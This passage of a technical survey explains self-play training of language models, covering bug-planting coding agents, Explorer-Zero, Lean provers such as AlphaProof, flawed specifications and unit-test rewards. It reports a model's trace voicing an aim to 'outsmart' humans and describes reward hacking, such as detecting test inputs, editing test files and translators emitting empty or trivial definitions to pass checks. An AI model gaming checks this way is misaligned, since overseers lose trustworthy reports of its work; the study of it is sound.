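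Zhao and colleagues also reported what they call an "uh-oh moment", when the Llama model wrote in a reasoning trace that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One trace from a small model is weak evidence that it had such a goal. But the interpreter checks only answers, so training would not have discouraged the model from writing this, and no person had reviewed the tasks. The researchers conclude that systems like this still need human oversight.

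### Planting and repairing bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe Self-play SWE-RL, in which one model plants bugs in an existing software repository and then tries to repair them. A repository holds a project's code, usually with its tests and a history of past changes. They explain their use of existing repositories with a thought experiment in which a person who practises only with a Python interpreter could master Python but would never learn most of what is in real software.

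1. The proposer explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and writes scripts that run them and read the results.
2. It breaks the code by deleting large parts of it or by undoing changes recorded in the history. Then it removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. A program checks the bug. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail on the broken code. For every file that the proposer changed, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass, which rules out irrelevant changes.
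4. The solver receives the broken code and the tests that the proposer took out, which specify what the repaired code should do.
5. When the solver submits a repair, the program puts back the original test files, so that the solver can't succeed by editing them, and runs the tests. The repair counts only if all of them pass.

The program also deletes the repository's history before the solver starts, because the history contains the correct code. If a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new task. These second-generation bugs are more like those programmers introduce by accident.

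The researchers started with a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They trained another copy in the same repositories using human-written issue descriptions and the matching tests, and the self-play copy stayed ahead of it throughout training. The skill also carried over to a different form of task, since the benchmarks describe issues in ordinary English and the self-play training did not.

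People still wrote the code, tests and history in the repositories, and someone had to install the other software that each project needs to run. The model isn't told which tests exist or how to run them, but every test file it uses must already be in the repository, so the project's programmers still decide what the code should do. People no longer have to describe each bug and match it with tests that confirm a repair.

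The experiments also suggest that the difficulty reward matters less than the derivation implies. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer for any valid bug, regardless of the pass rate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a pass rate from a few attempts is too noisy, and that a single number gives the proposer little information about what made a bug hard. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the overall score from 46.8 to 45.4. When *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated that comparison with the coding model, solver-only training scored 55.0% on code and 48.0% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the difficulty reward.

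A proposer that gets no reward of its own can still change as the solver trains, because the two share a network. This setup seems to produce enough tasks of useful difficulty. A fixed supply of tasks is worse, since a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play improved less than one that kept planting new bugs.

### Explorer-Zero: doing a task before setting it

A system that writes its own coding problems can run Python to compute the answers or use the tests that come with a software repository. An agent that manages a person's music, payments and to-do lists has neither, and the model that proposes its tasks often can't tell at the start which goals are possible. Designing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because each one must be achievable and needs a check that the agent can't easily pass without doing the task.

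Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, have the proposer carry out each task before setting it. Their most realistic test is AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps with fictional users, which an agent operates by writing code. One task goes like this:

1. The proposer looks around the apps and declares a task that it intends to do.
2. It does the task. Along the way it can mark intermediate results as subtasks, and each time a program saves the state of the environment.
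3. When it has finished, it writes the final task description, and the program saves the final state.
4. The program resets the environment and gives the solver only the description. It then compares the states that the solver reaches with the saved ones.

The saved state serves as the answer key and shows that the task is possible, since the proposer has just done it. Early in training, one proposer added one entry to a to-do list and set that as the task. Later, it looked through a user's liked songs on Spotify, created a playlist called "Evening Reflections: Melancholic Melodies", and added four songs. The resulting task named the playlist and all four songs.

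The comparison covers only what has changed since the start. In AppWorld, it covers the apps that the proposer changed and that the description mentions. If a subtask only requires looking something up, the solver has to make the same request and get the same value.

#### Credit for partial success

Long tasks often have very low pass rates. The experiments used groups of 16 attempts per task. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of that size gives no training signal 85% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take 299 attempts per task. Liu and colleagues instead give the solver partial credit. The solver receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the fraction of subtasks it completed.

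Let qⱼ be the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly j of the K subtasks. If all G attempts fail, the chance that they still earn equal rewards is

q₀^G + q₁^G + … + q_K^G

Without partial credit, 16 failed attempts always earn no reward. If 90% of failed attempts complete no subtasks and 10% complete one, the chance that all 16 earn no reward falls to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so even a little variation among the failures restores most of the signal. In the AppWorld runs, 22% of attempts earned no reward by the end of training, compared with 39% without subtasks.

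The proposer earns 1 − |2p − 1| for difficulty, plus 0.3 for each subtask that doesn't repeat another and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. In AppWorld, different apps count as different kinds of action.

#### Results

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text-based simulations of household chores and school science. R-Zero and Self-Challenging are earlier self-play methods. R-Zero has no independent answer key and accepts whatever answer most of the solver's attempts agree on. Self-Challenging uses a proposer that doesn't learn. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

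| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| RL on human-annotated tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-annotated tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, training on self-written tasks came within 3 points of training on human-annotated ones, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. The gaps were larger in the other two environments, at about 7 and 11 points. Training on both kinds of task worked best in all three, but those runs had 200 steps of self-play before the human-annotated tasks, and the extra training may explain some of the gain.

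It was essential that the proposer do each task before writing it. In one AppWorld comparison, the proposer instead wrote tasks from a description of the environment, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts served as the answer. The 30B agent scored 29.46% with this method. It scored 45.83% when the proposer acted first and saved its final state as the answer, and 59.67% when subtasks were also added. In ScienceWorld, the agent scored 4.80% when the proposer did not act first, worse than with no training.

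#### What people still built

Explorer-Zero does without human-written task descriptions and tests. People still had to build the applications, fill them with fictional users' data, and make it possible to reset everything to the same starting point. This work took months for AppWorld. The researchers also wrote the rules for comparing states, some of which depend on the environment. In ALFWorld, for instance, the comparison has to treat two apples as interchangeable, or the solver would fail for picking up the wrong one.

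Like the calculator that could check 6 × 12 − 50 but not the story about the baker, the state comparison checks only part of the task. It confirms that the solver reached the saved state, but not that this state matches the description. Suppose the proposer adds four songs at random and describes the task as adding the user's favourites. A solver that adds the real favourites will be marked wrong. The task would still pass a filter that requires every app or object named in the description to appear in the proposer's actions. The scores on AppWorld's own human-written tests suggest that such mismatches were not common enough to ruin the training.

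### Narrow and repetitive tasks

A Go player has to find better moves to remain a difficult opponent, but a proposer has much easier ways to keep its tasks difficult. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer can add digits until the solver fails often enough, and add more whenever the solver improves. The pass rate stays on target indefinitely, but the solver learns nothing except multiplication. If the proposer also writes the tests, it doesn't even need a hard task, because it can write a test that fails at random.

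The second trick is hypothetical, but researchers have repeatedly measured the loss of variety. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to plant bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Explorer-Zero's tasks became more intricate but less varied during training. The share that used more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, even though the proposer earned a bonus for each app.

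Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied the problem in mathematics, R-Zero's original setting. Most of the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds. The usual measures of repeated wording hardly changed, because the proposer was rephrasing a small set of question templates. After five rounds, only 6.4% of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions were in the target difficulty range. The solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 38.9% it scored without training.

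The range of generated tasks is likely to narrow somewhat even when the reward is well designed. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) attributes this to the model sampling outputs it already assigns high probability, which favours tidy, familiar tasks over rare patterns such as subtle metaphors or unusual paradoxes. RL then makes the templates that earned a reward even more probable.

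#### Rewarding or forcing variety

The most direct remedy is to reward the proposer for variety or penalise it for repetition, but the evidence for this is mixed. R-Zero penalised similar wording within a batch, and its proposer still fell back on templates. Explorer-Zero gave a bonus for using different apps, and its tasks still narrowed, though more slowly with the subtask reward than without it.

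Showing the proposer its own past tasks seems to help more. When Zhao and colleagues removed the earlier examples from Absolute Zero's prompts, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than when they left the proposer untrained. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies self-play to mathematical optimisation, also limits how many problems of the same structure may enter the pool. Two problems count as the same if they belong to the same family, have the same number of variables and the same number of constraints, and are both maximisation or both minimisation problems.

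Dineen and colleagues restrict the proposer's vocabulary instead. For each batch, they randomly select 15% or 25% of all tokens and block the proposer from using them, except for a few needed for formatting. Because the blocked set changes with each batch, the proposer can't settle on a fixed phrasing. With 25% blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score rose from 39.4% to 43.8%.

The researchers also trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on questions from each version of the loop, using only those whose answers a stronger model had confirmed. The model scored 41.3% when trained on the restricted proposer's questions and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones, so the restricted proposer's questions were themselves better. But the method is sensitive to model size. With a 4-billion-parameter proposer and solver, forbidding 25% of tokens lowered the score from 38.3% to 36.5%,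 while forbidding 15% raised it to 39.3%. Forbidding tokens also hurt performance when the proposer was larger than the solver.

#### Human problems as a guide

A small set of human problems can show which kinds of variety are useful. *CompassPlay* uses 32 competition problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never sees. For each proposed task, the method computes the direction in which training on it would move the solver's parameters and compares this with the direction for the 32 human problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This reward distinguishes between tasks with the same pass rate, which the difficulty reward can't do.

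Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on code and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The gain on code is fairly clear, but the gain on mathematics is less certain because those scores varied by almost 3 points across three runs.

The method went wrong when the proposer could see the reference. In a second experiment, the models worked on theorems in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. Each prompt included a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof set the target direction, so the easiest way to match the direction was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

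Multiplying the difficulty reward by a novelty score, which falls as wording overlap increases, cut the copies to under 0.5%. The solver then proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward alone. Rewarding only novelty also eliminated copying, but the solver proved fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward alone.

*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases the proposer's reward on how much the solver's score changes on a fixed test of human-written competition problems, which the solver takes after each batch of tasks. The method also discards tasks with an estimated pass rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. It improved a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by 4.9 points on average.

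The researchers call the method data-free because they count only the data used after the proposer's initial training. That training used 4,000 human-made problems, because an unskilled proposer tends to write ambiguous or unhelpful tasks. Those problems and the fixed test still require a modest amount of human work, but much less than writing every training problem.

#### Documents and code as source material

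Existing human material can also supply the variety. Wei and colleagues got better results when they told the proposer to delete large pieces of code, and the best results when it could also undo past changes from a repository's history. The history contains programmers' real mistakes, which are more varied than the ones the model generates. Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on large, diverse collections of code or documents, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions so that it doesn't learn to exploit its reward. They also report that SPICE, a method whose proposer writes questions from documents, improved general reasoning more than methods without such material.

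In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a model that generates both its tasks and its feedback needs outside information to keep improving. They measured how much a model could learn from each of Absolute Zero's three kinds of task and found that the amount varied widely from one round to the next. In their view, more data is not enough, and the proposer should be able to choose which outside material to use. Documents, which people have usually already written for other purposes, can supply facts that are in neither the model nor a Python interpreter.

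## Mathematics and programming with a proof checker

A proof checker can confirm that a program is right for every input, whereas a Python interpreter can only confirm what the program prints for one input. A proof checker can also check a mathematical argument, which an interpreter can't do. For either use, someone must write the claim and its proof in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning.

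### How Lean checks a proof

Most work in this area uses Lean and Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written in Lean. To prove a statement, a person or model applies *tactics*, small programs that each move the proof forward a step. After each tactic, Lean displays the known facts and what is left to prove. When nothing is left, the tactics have produced a complete record of the argument, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks all of it.

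In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that turns a proof of the first part into a proof of the second. A proof that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true is therefore a function that swaps the two entries of a pair. Lean's kernel only has to check that this function takes and returns the right kinds of object, which is mechanical however long the proof gets.

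Lean's kernel is a sound verifier, which makes it very useful for self-generated data. STaR kept bad reasoning whenever it happened to end in the right answer. Lean checks the reasoning itself, so a lucky final answer doesn't help. A model can write many invalid proofs, which waste computation but don't get into the training set.

A training system that uses Lean has to reject proofs that rely on "sorry", a placeholder for gaps the user means to fill later, or on axioms the user has added. Lean's kernel can also have bugs. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, mentions a past soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers fixed four hours after its discovery. Several independently written kernels now exist, so people can check an important proof with more than one.

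None of this helps to find statements worth proving. Nor does it ensure that a formal statement means what its writer intended.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. It treats a proof as a one-player game in which the position is whatever remains to be proved and the moves are tactics. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proving, only the longest part counts. Parts that take 3 and 8 more tactics therefore score −8 together, while parts that take 5 and 6 score −6, which encourages the program to divide the work evenly.

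DeepMind pretrained the 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, going over them roughly 50 times. It then trained the network on about 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib. Each pair shows what was left to prove at some point in a human-written proof and which tactic the person used next. Without this preparation, the network would have had to find Lean's vocabulary by trial and error.

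For reinforcement learning, AlphaProof then needed a large and varied collection of statements to prove. In Go, every game starts from the empty board, and self-play from there produces nearly all the positions the program has to learn about. Mathematics has no such starting position, because a proof attempt begins with one statement and ends when that statement is settled. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes never turns into a problem about inequalities.

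People have written plenty of mathematics problems, but very few in Lean. DeepMind therefore built a translator from ordinary language to Lean, a process called *auto-formalization*. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them, and DeepMind trained a Gemini model on these. The model then translated problems that already had a known correct translation, in a loop much like STaR's. A weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the expert's, and DeepMind added those it proved equivalent to the training data. The finished translator turned about 1 million human problems into about 80 million formal statements.

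Many of those versions were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right at the first attempt, and only a third of the combinatorics problems. A mistranslation changes the question, but Lean checks the proof against the changed question, so training still rewards only valid proofs. If an answer key had errors at that rate, training would reward wrong answers.

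Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 2n > n for every positive integer n, but its Lean translation covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 2 × 0 is not greater than 0. AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample n = 0, and the network can learn from the disproof because it is correct mathematics, though it may learn little. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof often settled wrong translations quickly, but that some were interesting problems in their own right.

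During RL, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The scheduler favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search for those that remained unsolved. The network trained only on tactics from successful proofs and disproofs. This is a form of expert iteration, with tree search as the expert. A tenth of the training data still came from Mathlib.

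Reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. Auto-formalization took about 100,000, so DeepMind spent more computation on producing formal statements than on training AlphaProof to prove them. People supplied the original problems, Mathlib and the pretraining text, but did not have to write proofs for the 80 million statements or grade AlphaProof's proofs.

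### Practising on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. A Gemini model, given 791 examples of problems paired with variants, writes variants of the new problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each hard problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original with the same RL loop, and Lean checks every proof.

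| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | University-level Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points to the 12-hour search's score, but it also used 1,000 times as much computation. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If search had kept improving at that rate, another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 and 13 points. By this rough estimate, training on variants did better than more search would have, but by much less than 15 points. Search may well have levelled off by then, in which case the advantage would be larger.

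Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest of the competition, which only five human contestants solved, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. This removed 99% and 98% of the wrong candidates for two problems but only 7% for the hardest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

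Hubert and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that research mathematics would be a harder step because it involves building new concepts as well as solving problems with known ones. A year later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code is about 17 million lines long, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), and a version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages, too long to publish. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof within a day and announced "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

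This is evidence of what a model can now do with a proof checker, though it doesn't show how much of the ability came from self-generated proofs. It also means a checker can certify a result long before people understand it.

### AlphaGeometry: theorems from a deduction engine

An earlier DeepMind system managed without human problems altogether. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe AlphaGeometry, which generates its theorems by working forwards from random diagrams:

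1. A program draws a random construction, such as a triangle with some extra points and lines.
2. A *deduction engine*, a program with fixed rules of geometry and algebra, derives everything it can from the construction.
3. For each conclusion, the program traces back which parts of the construction the derivation needed. Those parts and the conclusion form a theorem, and the derivation is its proof.

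The program has a proof before it states each theorem, so it wastes no attempts on false statements or on true ones it can't prove. Nearly a billion random constructions yielded 100 million different theorems, with proofs of up to 247 steps.

The most valuable generated theorems have proofs that use a point the theorem doesn't mention. Adding such points is the part of olympiad geometry that a deduction engine can't do by itself, since there are infinitely many to choose from. Suppose the construction has a triangle ABC, a point H where the altitudes from B and C meet, and the points D and E where those altitudes reach the opposite sides. The engine derives that the line AH is perpendicular to BC. The derivation needs D and E, but the theorem can be stated without them, so the program moves them into the proof as examples of helpful points to add. About 9% of the proofs contain such a step.

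Trinh and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on these theorems. To solve a problem, the engine derives what it can, and if it gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again. Of 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. The previous best program had solved 10. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when its language model had trained on only a fifth of the data.

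A fixed program made all the data before the network began to learn, so this is not self-play. The method needed no human-written problems, worked solutions or pretraining on human text, but people had to build the engine, its rules and a special language for geometry. That language can express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, even with combinatorial ones excluded. The method also depends on an engine that quickly derives most of what follows from a diagram, and few areas of mathematics have such an engine.

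### The Self-play Theorem Prover

*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the proposer–solver loop to Lean. It started from an existing Lean proof-writing model and LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements that other researchers had translated from human-written problems. The proposer receives a statement that the solver has already proved, its proof, and one theorem used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture.

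In one case, the proposer was given the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It produced 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved by a similar argument. Another conjecture was that a certain remainder is at most 1, when it is always 0, so it is a valid exercise but not one a textbook would include.

The proposer trains on conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in at most a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma added other filters because selecting for difficulty alone encourages contrived statements. They require the proof to use the given theorem, and they drop the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements. They also give more weight to the remaining conjectures whose topics resemble those of the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook.

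The main benefit of the proposer's conjectures is that they give the solver more correct proofs to learn from. In an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, the solver wrote 2.5 million proofs for statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. But it proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures. In the Lean experiment, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook after 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration with a different model. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from their own starting model, which is a fairer comparison, and self-play clearly outperformed it.

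The score is better than it looks because many of the unproved statements are false. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them and found that 13 can't be proved, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimate that a perfect solver would score between 39% and 69%. The system also spent about half its attempts on unproved statements, so by the end roughly a third of its attempts were probably hopeless. AlphaProof avoids much of this waste because it can also try to disprove a statement.

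People still supplied the proposer's starting statements. Dong and Ma contrast their system with an earlier one that learned without a pretrained model. The earlier system worked in a simplified formal setting with a limited set of possible proof steps, and it ran for 5 rounds, compared with about 50 for theirs.

#### Correct proofs of pointless statements

A sound verifier doesn't stop the proposer from degenerating over longer runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 Lean problems and had the proposer write a simpler, related problem for each one that remained unsolved. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, more than 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions were also nearly ten times as long.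 Lean correctly accepted the proofs, but practising on them did little to help the model solve the original problems.

Their remedy adds a third role, the guide, in which a frozen copy of the model scores each new statement for relevance and simplicity. The guide kept statements close to the originals in length and form. The researchers extrapolate that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They regard differences below 1.1 points as uncertain, so the guide's benefit is real but small. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered more. Without either the unsolved problem or the guide, self-play was no better than ordinary RL. Leaving the proposer untrained, as AlphaProof does with its variant generator, gave intermediate results because the solver soon mastered everything the proposer tended to write.

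The guide also contains some human judgement. Bailey and colleagues based the scoring instructions on the faults they found when reading the statements from a long trial run. A few people did this work, and it doesn't grow with the number of statements.

### Programs that come with proofs

The same approach works for software if the task is a *formal specification*, a mathematical description of the allowed inputs and the required output. Unlike a set of unit tests, a specification covers every allowed input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses such specifications as the tasks in self-play.

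One example is a specification for finding the largest number in a list. The list must have at least one entry, no entry may be greater than the result, and some entry must equal the result. The solver has to write the program and hints for the proof. One hint is that, at each point in the loop, the current result is the largest entry so far. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, then checks the program against the specification for every possible list.

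Their method, known as PSV, repeats these steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification in a pool, and Verus checks them.
2. The original model trains on the accepted solutions, with at most one per specification.
3. A program labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's pass rate.
4. The proposer sees twelve labelled examples and writes new specifications of a requested difficulty. The program removes duplicates and any that are malformed, which is about half, and adds the others to the pool.

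Verus is sound, but it may reject a correct program if the hints aren't good enough. GRPO would penalise the model for such programs, so Wilf and colleagues trained only on accepted ones, as in expert iteration.

A 3-billion-parameter model was tested on two sets of problems it had not trained on, verified versions of the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval.

| Training | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 |
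|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, no new problems | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PSV | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| PSV, training on all solutions without verification | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| PSV, no difficulty labels | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| PSV, same examples in every prompt | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Without verification, the new problems barely helped on MBPP and made the model worse on HumanEval. The difficulty labels mattered much less, perhaps because they controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. Increasing the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left HumanEval at about 14%.

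PSV needs no human-written solutions, but its pool starts with 274 specifications from human-written problems, translated from another verification language. The base model had also learned to program during pretraining. The test sets are small (78 and 85 problems), but the gap on MBPP is too large to be due to chance.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the specification for the largest number left out its last requirement, that some entry equal the result. A program could then ignore the list and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number the data type can hold. No entry can exceed that number, so the program would meet the faulty specification and Verus would correctly accept it.

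A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous than one that makes it false, which is relatively easy to notice because nobody can prove the statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. If the translator leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, the theorem is false and every proof attempt will fail. If it swaps two phrases, the theorem becomes the claim that for every point y in the set there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. That is true of any function, since x can be y itself, so a solver will prove it at once and the successful proof won't reveal the mistake.

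Some of these mistakes come from Lean's conventions. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists subtraction of natural numbers as one trap, because it stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns that the integral of a function that can't be integrated is also 0. Other mistakes happen because the translator finds the easiest way to satisfy a check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that counted a translation as successful if Lean reported no errors. In its first run, all five translations were empty files. Each new rule stopped one trick, but the system then found another. When the researchers required some content, for example, it defined a concept from number theory as simply "True".

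A translator can also correct an error in the claim it is translating, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how often translations were unfaithful in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so the system was less reliable when there was an error to find. In 12 cases the student had made a slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system repaired it because Lean wouldn't accept the statement otherwise.

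These problems are less serious for training than they sound. A proposer that writes specifications directly, as in PSV, isn't translating anything, so no intended meaning can be lost. Trivial specifications have a pass rate near 1, so a difficulty reward already discourages them. Specifications that are hard but useless, like the long "or" statements, still get through, and the model wastes practice on them but doesn't learn anything false.

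Checking takes more work when people want to rely on the result. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before the proof appeared. They confirmed that the statement was the intended one, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and that several independent kernels accepted the proof. The first test was easy because the short statement that specified what the 17 million lines of code had to prove was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it repeatedly.

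Most software has no formal statement of what it should do already available in a library. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. They had to revise the specification extensively before it described the behaviour they wanted.

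## Training when correctness cannot be checked exactly

Few tasks come with a formal specification, so most training relies on something weaker than a proof checker. The usual substitutes, from strongest to weakest, are unit tests, agreement among the model's own answers, a model acting as judge, and no filter. Each of the first three sometimes accepts wrong outputs, and training makes accepted outputs more common. A model can therefore learn to exploit the check's mistakes. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

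### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can pass by detecting the test inputs and printing the expected results. An agent that can edit the test files can also pass by changing them, so Self-play SWE-RL restores the original files before checking a repair.

Even without any cheating, tests become less reliable as problems get harder. Suppose they accept every correct program and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model's pass rate is s, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

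s / (s + (1 − s)f)

With f = 0.1, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 91% for a problem the model solves half the time, 71% at a pass rate of 0.2, and only 9% at a pass rate of 0.01. Most accepted programs are therefore wrong on the hard problems, where new training data would be most useful.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these wrong programs harm training. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write programs for introductory programming problems, then built several training sets of 1,300 programs each. The sets covered the same problems and differed only in the share of programs that passed every hidden test.

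| Share of training programs that pass every test | Gain on new problems, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Quadrupling the attempts per problem added 1.6 points when a program had to pass every test, but had no measurable effect when passing half the tests was enough.

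Strict tests are therefore better for methods that imitate accepted programs, such as expert iteration. They have a greater drawback for GRPO, which penalises correct programs that the tests reject by mistake.

The same researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games from a one-paragraph brief, keeping only games that launched without errors. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in genres it had not trained on. A weaker check, which only opened the project, accepted 887 of 888 games, although just 73 of them could launch. One round of training with the weaker check brought no gain. Launching doesn't show that a game matches its brief, but according to a judge not used in training, the number of games that both launched and matched their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100.

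Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An imperfect verifier is good enough* that reinforcement learning with up to 15% of the labels wrong came within 2 points of training on clean labels. But the errors were random and changed on every pass through the data, so the model had no pattern to exploit. A model might learn to exploit a test suite with a missing case, because the same error recurs on every pass.

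### Agreement among the model's own answers

If there are no tests and no answer key, a model can answer a question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a reward for reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.
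4. GRPO updates the model, using 32 of the 64 answers.

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four test sets rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions.

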